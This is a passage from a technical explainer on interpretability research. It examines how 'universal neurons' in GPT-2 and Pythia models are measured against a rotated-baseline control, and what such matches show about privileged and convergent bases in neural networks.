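We can estimate the size of this effect from the spectra that Jha and Reagen describe. In LLaMA-style layers, the variance along the $k$-th principal direction typically falls off roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 1.3. With $\alpha = 1.2$ and 3,072 dimensions, the first direction holds 22 percent of the variance, and the participation ratio is about 15. If all layers of the other network have this spectrum, the baseline is about 0.93 for a neuron whose activity coincides with the first direction and about 0.15 for one whose activity coincides with the hundredth.

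Both neurons are perfectly predictable from the layer, and both could have an exact counterpart there. If the layer's neurons are uncorrelated, its principal directions are the neurons' own axes, ordered by variance. The first neuron's counterpart is then the unit with the largest variance, which contributes heavily to nearly every random mixture. The second neuron's counterpart has a small variance, so it contributes little compared with other units. This difference doesn't affect the native search, because the Pearson correlation ignores scale. Rescaling every neuron to variance 1 before the rotation would weight them equally, making $\tau_i^2$ the plain average of the squared native correlations. Gurnee and colleagues rotate the activations without rescaling them.

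No single number can serve as the baseline for a whole network, because two neurons compared with the same layer can have the same best match and still differ widely in how much of that match random axes would reproduce. The excess correlation therefore subtracts each neuron's own baseline.

### A layer with one dominant direction

In the extreme case, a single principal direction holds nearly all of a layer's variance. Let $\lambda_1$ be the variance along it, $a_{i,1}$ the neuron's correlation with it, and $r_{j,1}$ the component of the random row $\mathbf{r}_j$ in that direction. All other terms become negligible, and the rotated correlation reduces to

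$$\bar{\rho}_{i,j} \approx \frac{r_{j,1}\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,a_{i,1}}{|r_{j,1}|\sqrt{\lambda_1}} = \pm\,a_{i,1}$$

The random number $r_{j,1}$ cancels except for its sign, so nearly every random axis has the same absolute correlation with the neuron. The correlation is positive for about half the axes and negative for the rest. The baseline approaches $|a_{i,1}|$ regardless of how many candidates the search includes. For example, if the neuron's correlation with the dominant direction is 0.8, its baseline will be about 0.8.

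The native neurons behave the same way because they also mostly follow the dominant direction. A best match of 0.8 would then be unremarkable, and the excess would be close to zero. This is a limiting case. Among 98,304 random axes, a few will be almost perpendicular to the dominant direction, and their correlations with neuron $i$ can exceed $|a_{i,1}|$ if the neuron also follows some of the remaining variance.

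A few unusual tokens can create a dominant direction. Gurnee and colleagues divided their text into contexts of 512 tokens and found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a sequence. Suppose one token in 512 has activations 100 times as far from the average as those of a typical token. It would contribute about 20 times as much variance as all the other tokens combined ($100^2/512 \approx 20$), so a single direction would account for about 95 percent of the variance. Any neuron that responds strongly to the marker would then have a baseline close to 1. Leaving these markers out of the calculation, as Gurnee and colleagues did, removes this source of high baselines.

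### Why more text does not lower the baseline

Statisticians call a related problem spurious correlation. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes how unrelated variables can show high correlations in a sample when there are many to search through.

If two independent Gaussian variables are observed $n$ times, the square of their sample correlation follows a beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) states. The squared rotated correlations in a layer with $n-1$ equal dimensions follow the same distribution. A baseline of 0.56 from 50 dimensions is therefore what one would get by searching 98,304 unrelated variables, each observed 51 times, for the highest correlation.

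Adding text increases the number of tokens but hardly changes the number of dimensions. Sampling noise is already negligible at 100 million tokens, so doubling the text would only make the estimate of the baseline more precise. A high baseline is a real property of the two networks. It arises when the other layer varies mainly along a few directions and the neuron's activity follows some of them. For example, a strong direction that separates computer code from prose would raise the baseline of any neuron that is more active on code.

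*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) points out that the distribution of the largest spurious correlation also depends on the covariance matrix of the variables searched. This matrix usually has to be estimated, but for a neural network, researchers can record as many activations as they need to measure it almost exactly.

### Signed and absolute correlations

Gurnee et al. and Nandan et al. take the highest signed correlation in both searches, so they choose a candidate with a correlation of 0.1 over one with −0.9. This suits a search for neurons that activate on the same inputs.

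Using absolute rather than signed correlations would hardly change the rotated baseline. A random row and its negative are equally likely, so positive and negative correlations are equally common, and taking absolute values would have about the same effect as doubling the number of candidates. The baseline would remain at about 0.07 with 4,096 equal dimensions and rise from 0.56 to 0.58 with 50.

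Signed and absolute correlations can give very different results in the native search. Suppose that a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and that neuron $i$ has a correlation of −0.9 with one of them and 0 with the rest. In a search of that layer alone, the best signed match is 0. The baseline is still about 0.05, because the squared correlation of 0.81 counts towards $\tau_i^2$ and random axes have no preferred sign, so some of them correlate positively with neuron $i$. The excess is therefore about −0.05 with signed correlations, but would be about 0.85 with absolute values.

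Strong negative correlations are possible only between neurons active on a large share of the text. Two neurons that are each active on 1 percent of tokens, but never on the same token, have a correlation of about −0.01, the lowest possible for such a pair. The choice of sign should therefore make little difference for sparse neurons, but neurons that are active much of the time could lose a strong negative match.

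### Comparison with the published baselines

Gurnee and colleagues chart the distribution of the rotated baseline for small and medium GPT-2 and for Pythia-160M, a language model similar in size to small GPT-2. They don't give averages or percentiles, so their results can't be compared precisely with the numbers above. A stricter test would calculate $\tau_i$ for every neuron from its native correlations and the layer's variances, and compare the predicted maximum with the one found by rotation. The two should agree closely where the effective dimension is high, but where a few directions dominate, the prediction would also need the layer's full covariance matrix.

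## Excess correlation in GPT-2 and Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues measured excess correlation in three sets of language models. The first two were small and medium GPT-2, which a group at Stanford University had trained from five seeds each. Gurnee's team labels the models of each size a to e. As a supporting comparison, the team repeated the measurement on Pythia-160M, from the research group EleutherAI, which has the same 12 layers of 3,072 neurons as small GPT-2.

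The GPT-2 models were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and Pythia-160M was trained on the Pile. The measurement used 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set for all the models. The Pile includes computer code and medical abstracts, so the measurement covers some kinds of text that were rare in the GPT-2 models' training data.

The study always uses model a as the reference, comparing each of its neurons with every neuron in models b, c, d and e. The published percentages therefore describe only model a's neurons. The study gives no counts with another model as the reference, so it is unclear how much the percentages would vary from one seed to the next.

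### Correlations without stored activations

At four bytes per number, the activations of two medium models over 100 million tokens would fill about 79 terabytes. Gurnee and colleagues put the figure at 36 petabytes. This is roughly 500 times too high, perhaps because they counted 100 million contexts of 512 tokens instead of 100 million tokens. Either amount is impractical to store, so they rearranged the correlation formula:

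$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2 - n\bar{x}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2 - n\bar{y}^2}}$$

Here $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two neurons' activations at token $t$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their means. Everything on the right-hand side can be computed from sums over tokens, so a program can run both models on a batch of text, add the results to running totals, and discard the activations.

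For example, take a neuron with activations 0, 0, 4, 0, 1 and another with 0, 0, 8, 0, 2. The products add up to 34, the squares add up to 17 and 68, and the means are 1 and 2. The formula gives $(34 - 10)/(\sqrt{12}\sqrt{48}) = 24/24 = 1$, the same as calculating the correlation from the full lists.

For two medium models, the program keeps four lists of 98,304 numbers (a mean and a sum of squares for each neuron in each model) and one table with a sum of products for every pair. The table takes about 39 gigabytes, regardless of how much text the program processes. The rotated search can use the same method if the program multiplies each batch of a layer's activations by the same random matrix before adding them to the totals.

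This saves storage but not arithmetic. Comparing one pair of medium models still takes almost $10^{18}$ multiplications, and that number grows with the square of the number of neurons in each model.

### Averaging over four models

A neuron's excess correlation is its best-match correlation minus its rotated baseline, averaged over the four comparison models.

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four models are 0.78, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.79, and its rotated baselines are 0.21, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.23. The differences are 0.57, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.56. Their average is 0.56, which is above the cutoff of 0.5, so this neuron would count as universal.

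Because the formula averages over models, a neuron can pass without a counterpart in every model. An excess of 0.7 in three models and 0 in the fourth averages 0.525. The formula also doesn't measure how well the neuron's partners in different models match one another, although strong matches with the neuron guarantee some correlation between the partners. If neuron $i$ has a correlation of 0.8 with its partners in models b and c, those partners have a correlation of at least $2 \times 0.8^2 - 1 = 0.28$ with each other.

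### How many neurons pass

Few neurons pass the cutoff in any of the three sets:

| Reference model | Neurons | Reported share above 0.5 | Number above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |

Gurnee and colleagues give an exact neuron count only for the medium model; the other two counts follow from the percentages. The medium model's count and percentage disagree slightly, since 1,253 out of 98,304 neurons is 1.27 percent, and 1.23 percent would be about 1,209 neurons. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2024 repeats both figures. The discrepancy of about 44 neurons affects none of the study's conclusions.

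Small GPT-2 has more universal neurons than medium GPT-2, even though it has little more than a third as many neurons in total, which surprised Gurnee's team. Neither size nor training recipe alone can explain the difference. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as small GPT-2 but a much lower share above the cutoff, and small and medium GPT-2 share a training recipe. The difference also does not depend on the 0.5 cutoff, since medium GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have almost identical distributions of best-match correlation, rotated baseline and excess, while small GPT-2 differs from both.

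### Agreement among the comparison models

An average over four models could hide large differences between them, so Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron's best-match correlation in each of the four comparison models and subtracted the lowest from the highest. In GPT-2 medium, this gap averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones.

The figure for all neurons is weaker evidence than it may seem. The highest and lowest of four random draws typically differ by about twice the standard deviation. In the idealised layers of the previous section, the rotated baseline had a standard deviation of about 0.03 with 50 effective dimensions, so the highest and lowest of four rotated searches would differ by about 0.06 without any matching neurons. A small gap is therefore expected for neurons with no real counterpart in any of the models.

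The figure for universal neurons, 0.105, is more informative because the gaps would be several times larger if many of these neurons had passed the cutoff on strong matches in only two or three models. With a gap of 0.105 and similar baselines in all four models, a neuron that just passes the cutoff would have an excess of at least 0.4 in its worst comparison model. Most universal neurons thus seem to have a counterpart in every seed tested.

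### Matches at similar depth

The search can match a neuron in the first layer of one model with a neuron in the last layer of another. For each layer of model a, Gurnee's team calculated what share of its neurons had their best match in each layer of the other models. The matches were concentrated at similar depths. If depth made no difference, each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium would receive about 4 percent of them. Gurnee's team interprets the concentration as a sign that neurons perform computations specific to their depth.

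This result covers all neurons, about 99 percent of which fall below the cutoff. It could arise without any shared neurons if layers at the same depth carry similar information, because random axes in the corresponding layer would then also give the highest correlations. Counting how many of the rotated searches' best matches fall in each layer would distinguish between the two explanations, but the study does not report this.

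The pattern could still reduce the work in studies of larger models, where Gurnee's team suggest comparing only adjacent layers. In medium GPT-2, comparing each layer only with those at the same depth and immediately before and after it would leave 70 of the 576 layer pairs, or about an eighth.

### What universal neurons respond to

To find out what the universal neurons do, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit or whether it is a plural noun. Some labels came from the vocabulary and others from spaCy, a program that analyses grammar. The score is the share of a neuron's variance that the label accounts for:

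$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid \mathbf{y}=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid \mathbf{y}=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ holds the neuron's activations, $\mathbf{y}$ holds the labels, $\beta$ is the share of tokens labelled yes, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. If the neuron has one fixed activation on the yes tokens and another on the rest, both variances in the numerator are zero and the score is 1. If the label is unrelated to the neuron's activations, the score is close to 0. For a yes-or-no label, the score equals the squared Pearson correlation between the activations and the label, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71.

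The tests and the manual inspection produced six main families:

- **Unigram neurons** are active on a particular word or part of a word, such as "on". They are the most common family and occur mainly in the first two layers.
- **Alphabet neurons**, a subclass of unigram neurons, are most active on a single letter, such as "B", and less so on tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters have at least one such neuron above the cutoff.
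- **Previous-token neurons** depend on the token before the current one. One is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6, counting from 0.
- **Position neurons** depend on how far into the context a token is, whatever the token may be. An example would be a neuron that is active only near the start. They are concentrated in layers 0 to 2.
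- **Syntax neurons** respond to grammatical features such as negation, and occur throughout the network.
- **Semantic neurons** respond to a topic or type of text. One is most active on the names of places in Japan, another in medical writing.

The unigram and position families seem redundant. Before the first MLP layer, the model adds a vector for each token and another for its position, and those vectors could store what these neurons compute. Gurnee's team suggest that the unigram neurons extend the token vectors, giving them more capacity.

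The families make it plausible that universal neurons are usually interpretable, but Gurnee's team calls its classification partial and does not report how many of the 1,253 neurons fit into it, or how many neurons below the cutoff would. Automatic labels are least suited to the semantic family, where the team relied on the Pile's subdivisions and on topics labelled by hand, and it expects to have missed many interpretable neurons.

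### Roles that appear in the weights

Another way to describe a neuron is by its effect on the model's output. At the end of the network, a matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$ converts the residual stream into a score for each vocabulary token, and higher scores mean higher predicted probabilities. The product $\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{out}}$, where $\mathbf{w}_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the neuron's column of output weights, approximates how the neuron changes those scores.

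Almost all universal neurons in the later layers had one of three effects on token scores. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the scores of every token that begins with a space and lowering the scores of the others.

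Gurnee and colleagues then examined the output weights of all neurons in all five medium models. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. The pattern was much the same in every seed, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results. This similarity between the neuron populations at each depth is a separate form of universality. It is measured without activation correlations or a rotated baseline, and it does not require a one-to-one correspondence between neurons.

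Gurnee's team also used the weights, without needing the excess correlation, to find a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that has unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the token scores. Before $\mathbf{W}_U$ is applied, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. This neuron writes in directions that $\mathbf{W}_U$ largely ignores, so its main effect is to increase the divisor, which shrinks all the scores and brings the predicted probabilities closer together. When the team forced the neuron to higher activations, the predictions became less certain, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. They compared it with twenty neurons chosen at random from the last two layers.

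### Conclusions and stated limits

In the January 2024 version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues describe their percentages as further evidence that individual neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". In the journal version, they omit this statement and report only that about 1 to 5 percent of neurons pass a certain threshold of universality. The narrower wording fits the evidence better, because the percentage depends on the cutoff and a neuron that exists in only one network could still be the right unit for explaining that network.

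Both versions conclude that universality is an effective way to find interpretable neurons without deciding in advance what to look for. The journal version adds two reasons to expect this. First, Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that the most important features in their toy models tend to have their own neurons, and the same features should be important in networks trained on the same data. Second, a polysemantic neuron is unlikely to have an exact counterpart, because a second network would have to combine the same unrelated features.

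Some invented numbers illustrate the second argument. If there are 10,000 features and each neuron responds to three of them at random, there are about 167 billion combinations, 1.7 million times the number of neurons in GPT-2 medium, so a neuron would almost never have an exact counterpart. Only about 2 percent of neurons would have a counterpart that shares two of their three features. If each neuron responded to a single feature, almost every neuron would have a counterpart. Real networks do not combine features entirely at random, so partial matches would be more common than in this example.

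Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal, and the journal version adds a chart of how many neurons pass at each cutoff. Their models have only hundreds of millions of parameters, because training several large models from different seeds is expensive. They varied only the seed, since models from different families often split text into different tokens, which makes their activations hard to align. Their interpretations depend on manual judgement and predefined labels. They also note that studying a few individual neurons ignores the vast majority of what the network computes, and propose repeating the experiments with learned dictionaries of features instead of neurons.

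### Larger and newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full measurement, with several seeds and a rotated baseline, on a larger or newer language model. Nandan and colleagues reused the measure on Stanford's small GPT-2 models from earlier in training, so their work is not an independent replication.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) published the closest follow-up at larger scale, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. To compare models with different tokenizers, they divided the text only at points where both models' tokens end, and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's most correlated neuron. The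 number of shared neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons, so the fraction that were shared fell.

This method can match two neurons even if their correlation is low, because it only requires each to be the other's best match. Dravid and colleagues ran one control with untrained networks and another in which they shuffled the text positions of one model. The shuffled control left only about 20 to 100 matches, which rules out chance as the main source of the shared neurons. The rotated baseline used for excess correlation preserves the information that trained networks have in common, but neither of these controls does, so the results do not establish how much the neurons' own axes contribute.

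The follow-up does provide some evidence that shared neurons are easier to interpret, because it includes a comparison group. Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron in OpenCLIP image models had a single visual feature in common. They tested five groups of 100 shared neurons and five matched groups of other neurons. As model size increased, the proportion judged to respond to a single feature rose among the shared neurons and fell among the others.

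They also used a shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several programming languages. The neuron scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of the JavaScript it found with the share of its selection that was JavaScript. A neuron that was also active on JavaScript but had no mutual best match scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. Because the comparison used only one neuron of each kind, it doesn't show how selective shared neurons usually are.

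## What an excess shows about privileged and convergent bases

A large excess correlation means that a neuron matches one of another network's neurons much better than it matches random axes of the same layers. Researchers discuss such results in terms of two different properties, a privileged basis and a convergent basis. For MLP neurons, an excess is direct evidence of convergence but adds little to what the architecture already implies about privilege.

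### Privilege, convergence and interpretability

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged if something about the architecture makes its directions special, which makes features more likely to align with them. Word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words, are their example of a space without a privileged basis. As with the residual stream, one can change the axes and adjust the weights that follow without affecting the model's outputs, so there is no reason to expect an individual axis to mean anything.

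Convergence is a relation between networks. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) ask whether two networks trained from different starting points are the same up to a reordering of the neurons in each layer. If $\mathbf{V}_a$ and $\mathbf{V}_b$ hold the activations of corresponding layers on the same inputs, full convergence means that $\mathbf{V}_b = \mathbf{P}\mathbf{V}_a$ for some permutation matrix $\mathbf{P}$. Real networks can fall well short of this, with only some neurons recurring across networks.

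A basis can be privileged and convergent even if people can't interpret its axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish convergence from content. Researchers can test for convergence without deciding what an axis means, but a test of content needs an external target, such as sentiment or grammatical number. For example, a neuron that combines the same two unrelated features in every run is convergent but hard to interpret. A neuron for Japanese place names is interpretable even if it appears in only one run and so isn't convergent.

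### Why MLP neurons are privileged before training

Brown and colleagues point out that in a network of two linear layers, the second layer can undo any rotation of the first, so a single hidden unit could represent almost anything without changing what the network computes. An elementwise nonlinearity between the layers removes this freedom.

Two neurons are enough to show why. Take the ReLU, a nonlinearity that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the neurons receive the values $(0, 1)$ for one input and $(-1, 2)$ for another. The ReLU gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, so later layers can tell the two inputs apart. Now turn the values by 45 degrees before applying the ReLU:

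$$\mathbf{R} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The values become $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-2.12, 0.71)$, and the ReLU turns both into $(0, 0.71)$. The two inputs now have identical activations, so no later layer can separate them.

A layer's neuron basis is privileged because of the layer's formula alone, whatever its weights and training data. The layer can apply its threshold to one quantity separately only if that quantity lies along a neuron's axis. This favors features that align with neurons, although superposition works against such alignment.

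Bird's autoencoder experiments show that the incentive can take effect during training. He placed no activation function immediately before the layer he measured, so the clustering around his chosen directions had to come from the learned weights. The clustering appeared only after training, and in one example it apparently formed around only some of the directions. A privileged basis therefore makes alignment more likely but does not ensure that a feature will align with every axis.

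### From an excess to a privileged basis

One can reason from a large excess to a privileged basis as follows:

1. A neuron in one network matches a native axis of another network far better than it matches any of the rotated axes.
2. The rotation changed only the axes.
3. The two networks therefore share that axis.
4. Training runs whose axes were arbitrary would not share one.
5. The basis is therefore privileged, at least for that neuron.

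A large excess shows that a native axis is unusually close to the direction that best predicts a given neuron, but the two need not coincide. The rotated baseline searches only 98,304 random axes in medium GPT-2, and the best direction always predicts the neuron at least as well as the native axis does. Suppose the best native axis has a correlation of 0.7 with the neuron, while a linear prediction from the whole layer reaches 0.9. If the layer's neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the cosine of the angle between the native axis and the best direction is $0.7/0.9$, which gives an angle of about 39 degrees.

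A rotation preserves distances and linearly readable information, but it replaces sparse activations with nearly normal ones, which affects how much the networks must share to produce an excess. Consider two neurons that are each on for 1 percent of tokens, with half of those tokens in common. Their correlation is about 0.49. A normally distributed coordinate can have a correlation of at most 0.27 with either neuron, so the excess is at least 0.2, even though only half of each neuron's active tokens are shared. This isn't an error in the control, since the sparse activity belongs to the native axes, but it means that "sharing an axis" is a matter of degree. With a baseline of 0.1, such a neuron could pass the 0.5 cutoff if it shared about 60 percent of its active tokens with its partner.

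Two networks can also share axes for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Two linear networks trained from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order would end up with the same axes, although nothing in the architecture favours those axes. Using different seeds avoids this. The activation function is harder to rule out, because it can produce a small excess even in untrained networks. For two untrained layers of 512 ReLU neurons, with independent Gaussian weights on 27 uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs, a rough calculation gives a typical best match of about 0.45 between the native neurons and about 0.39 after rotation. The native candidates have the same ReLU shape as the neuron being matched, while random mixtures mostly lose it. Before the ReLU, the expected excess would be zero, because a rotated Gaussian weight matrix has the same distribution as the original.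 The ReLU's effect is far too small to explain an excess of 0.5, but it could account for part of an excess of 0.05.

It is therefore reasonable to conclude from a large excess that the basis is privileged, but for MLP neurons the nonlinearity had already established this. The excess also shows that a particular axis recurs in other runs. The same measurement would tell us more about privilege in the residual stream, where the architecture does not settle the question. The conclusion also applies only to the neurons that have the excess, since finding a counterpart for one neuron does not show that the rest of the layer has counterparts.

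### Privileged axes that differ between runs

A small excess does not imply that the basis is unprivileged. Two networks with elementwise nonlinearities can represent the same features but combine them differently in their neurons.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how superposition lowers the correlation between matched neurons. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature and its best partner in the other responds equally to $n$ features, including that one, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. If one network pairs its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other pairs them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, each neuron shares one of its two features with its best partner, and their correlation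 is 0.5.

We can calculate the excess using the formula for the rotated baseline. Suppose each network has one layer of 4,096 neurons and stores every feature in exactly one neuron. In the example with shifted pairs, the best match is 0.5 and the baseline is about 0.04, so the excess is 0.46, just below the usual cutoff. If every neuron combines ten features and shares only one of them with its best partner, the match is 0.1 and the baseline is about 0.02, so the excess is only 0.08, even though both networks still have a privileged basis.

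Longon and colleagues also showed that training can produce such differences. They trained pairs of small ReLU autoencoders from different seeds to reconstruct 64 features, each active 10 percent of the time, with 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons. Because the weights map features directly to neurons, the researchers could compare how each pair arranged the features that both networks represented well. Almost every neuron's best match was below 0.5. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, so missing features cannot explain the low matches.

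They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. This second network rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each number will correspond to one feature. Matching these numbers instead of neurons greatly raised the agreement for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the agreement for the 8-neuron pair, perhaps because those two networks had fewer features in common. Networks can also share features in the residual stream without sharing axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that Pythia-70M seeds match better there after an orthogonal rotation.

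A low excess is thus evidence against convergence only if the baseline is low, and it is not evidence against privilege. A neuron that follows a layer's strongest direction can have an exact counterpart and still have an excess of only 0.07, because random axes reach a correlation of 0.93. Papers need to report the best match and the baseline alongside the excess to distinguish this case from a neuron with no counterpart.

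### Retraining after a rotation

Brown and colleagues tested for privilege by rotating a trained network's layers and letting the later layers adapt. They used a Myrtle-CNN, a small image classifier that they had trained to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the first layer's values by a random rotation before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained all the later ones on the same images. They then did the same with each later layer in turn, keeping the earlier layers frozen.

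Even after retraining, accuracy was significantly lower, and the error grew as deeper layers were rotated. The error rose by about as much as it did when the same layers kept random weights and only the later ones were trained, so training the rotated layers had brought little benefit. Rotating one layer at a time also raised the error significantly, again with worse results deeper in the network. Rotating the first few layers did relatively little harm, which fits earlier findings that random features can replace the early layers of an image network without much loss.

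The retraining experiment had to rotate the activations before the nonlinearity, because the next layer could exactly undo a later rotation by multiplying its weights by $\mathbf{R}^{\top}$. The random-rotation baseline for universal neurons does rotate activations after the nonlinearity, but only in recorded data, so the network itself is unchanged. Retraining therefore tests whether a network's computation depends on its axes, while the baseline tests whether another network has similar axes.

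The retraining result is good evidence that this small network has a privileged basis, but it doesn't imply that only one basis would work. A random rotation moves the learned weights to positions that training did not produce, whereas another training run can reach the same accuracy with a different set of axes that also suits the nonlinearity.

### Wider networks and untrained pairs

To test for convergence, Brown and colleagues compared separately trained networks using a measure that they call permutation correlation. For a layer with $n$ neurons, it is

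$$\max_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(X^{1}_{i},\,X^{2}_{p(i)}\right)$$

where $X^1_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the first network, and the maximum is over all one-to-one assignments $p$ to neurons in the second. They average over layers and treat a value near 1 as full agreement, which implies that they normalise the activations and divide by the number of neurons.

They measured it on pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers, from the standard width up to 32 times as wide. Earlier studies had suggested that wide networks might be nearly the same apart from the order of their neurons, so there was reason to expect more agreement at greater width. When those studies reordered one network's neurons to match another's and averaged the two networks' weights, the averaged network performed better if both were wide. On CIFAR-10, the penalty from averaging had fallen below 2 percent.

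But the permutation correlation hardly changed with width, so closer agreement between neurons could not explain the smaller penalty. Brown and colleagues found that the penalty also shrank with width when they averaged two networks without reordering any neurons. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage when the networks were wider. They conclude that wide networks are more robust to noise and can tolerate averaging with another network even if the neurons do not match.

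Brown and colleagues also found that, at all but the narrowest widths, two networks with random weights had a higher permutation correlation than two trained networks. They take this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of neurons, since training should raise the correlation if it leads networks to the same basis.

A further experiment suggests that agreement in later layers depends on earlier ones. The researchers trained one network, copied its first few layers into a second, froze them there, and trained the second network's remaining layers from a new random start. Copying just two blocks significantly raised the permutation correlation, both in a ConvNeXt (a convolutional image network) trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Copying also made it easier to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other. Some of this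 agreement may come from the copying itself, because both architectures have skip connections, which carry a block's input to later blocks along with its output.

### What each control isolates

A positive excess over a rotated baseline is compatible with a trained pair matching less well than an untrained pair, because the two comparisons hold different things fixed.

A control with untrained networks keeps the architecture, inputs and activation function but removes the effects of training, so it measures whether training raised or lowered the match. However, training also changes how a layer's variance is distributed, which affects the match even without shared neurons. In an untrained network, a few broad properties of an image, such as its overall brightness, may account for much of the activity in every layer. Two such networks can have high correlations because their neurons respond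 to the same few properties.

Greater width can also increase the match between untrained networks. The untrained layers in the earlier calculation had 512 neurons and 27 inputs, like the first layer of the widest ResNet-20. With 16 neurons, as in the standard version, the typical best match would be about 0.24 instead of 0.45, because there are fewer random candidates. Brown and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide network would have no randomness in its starting weights, so untrained copies would match perfectly. This could explain why the narrowest networks were the exception, although their study did not test it.

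A rotated control keeps the trained layer's covariance spectrum and changes only its axes. It therefore accounts for matches that come from a few dominant directions, but doesn't reveal how much the match changed during training. Some invented numbers show how the two can give opposite verdicts:

| Pair of networks | Average match | Rotated baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
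| Trained | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Training raised the excess by 0.20 even though it lowered the match by 0.15, because the untrained match came mostly from a few dominant directions and the trained match came mostly from the axes. If only the match were compared, the untrained control would count against convergence. Measuring the excess in both untrained and trained pairs, as in this table, would isolate how much training contributes to shared axes.

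The results of Brown and colleagues are also averages over all neurons, which can hide a small shared group. If the match for 2 percent of neurons rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the average would rise by only 0.012. Their data show that image networks do not converge as a whole, which is compatible with the finding that a few percent of language-model neurons recur across seeds.

### When linear similarity forces neurons to match

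Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that convergence is mathematically unavoidable under certain conditions. They start from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a hard task are more likely to be alike.

They define two levels of agreement between the values that two networks compute just before a nonlinearity. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a single invertible affine map (a linear map plus a constant) converts one network's values into the other's for every input. They are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from order and, for ReLU networks, scale. A rotated copy of a layer is weakly but not strongly aligned with the original.

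Their first theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then every neuron in the earlier layer that the task uses has its own counterpart in the other network. For a ReLU network, a neuron counts as used if the inputs take it both above and below zero and the next layer reads its output. The proof follows the creases that these neurons create:

- A ReLU neuron contributes nothing when its input is negative and contributes in proportion to its input when it is positive. The next layer's values therefore have a crease, an abrupt change of slope, where the neuron's input crosses zero.
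- An affine map that loses no information cannot remove this crease or move it to different inputs.
- If the next layers of the two networks are weakly aligned, they must therefore have creases at the same inputs.
- Each crease marks where one neuron's input is zero. Two affine functions that are zero in the same places are proportional, so the corresponding neurons match up to scale.

For example, if one network's two neurons have creases along the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane, a version rotated by 45 degrees has creases along the diagonals. The two networks are still weakly aligned before the ReLU, but the creases prevent weak alignment at the next layer.

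The theorem guarantees that the matched share of the layer is at least

$$\frac{m_{\ell}(\varepsilon)}{d_{\ell}}$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the fewest neurons a network of that design can use and still bring the task's loss down to $\varepsilon$. A task is hard in this sense if it needs most of the layer. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and the task needs 3,000 of them, at least 73 percent of the layer's neurons have counterparts.

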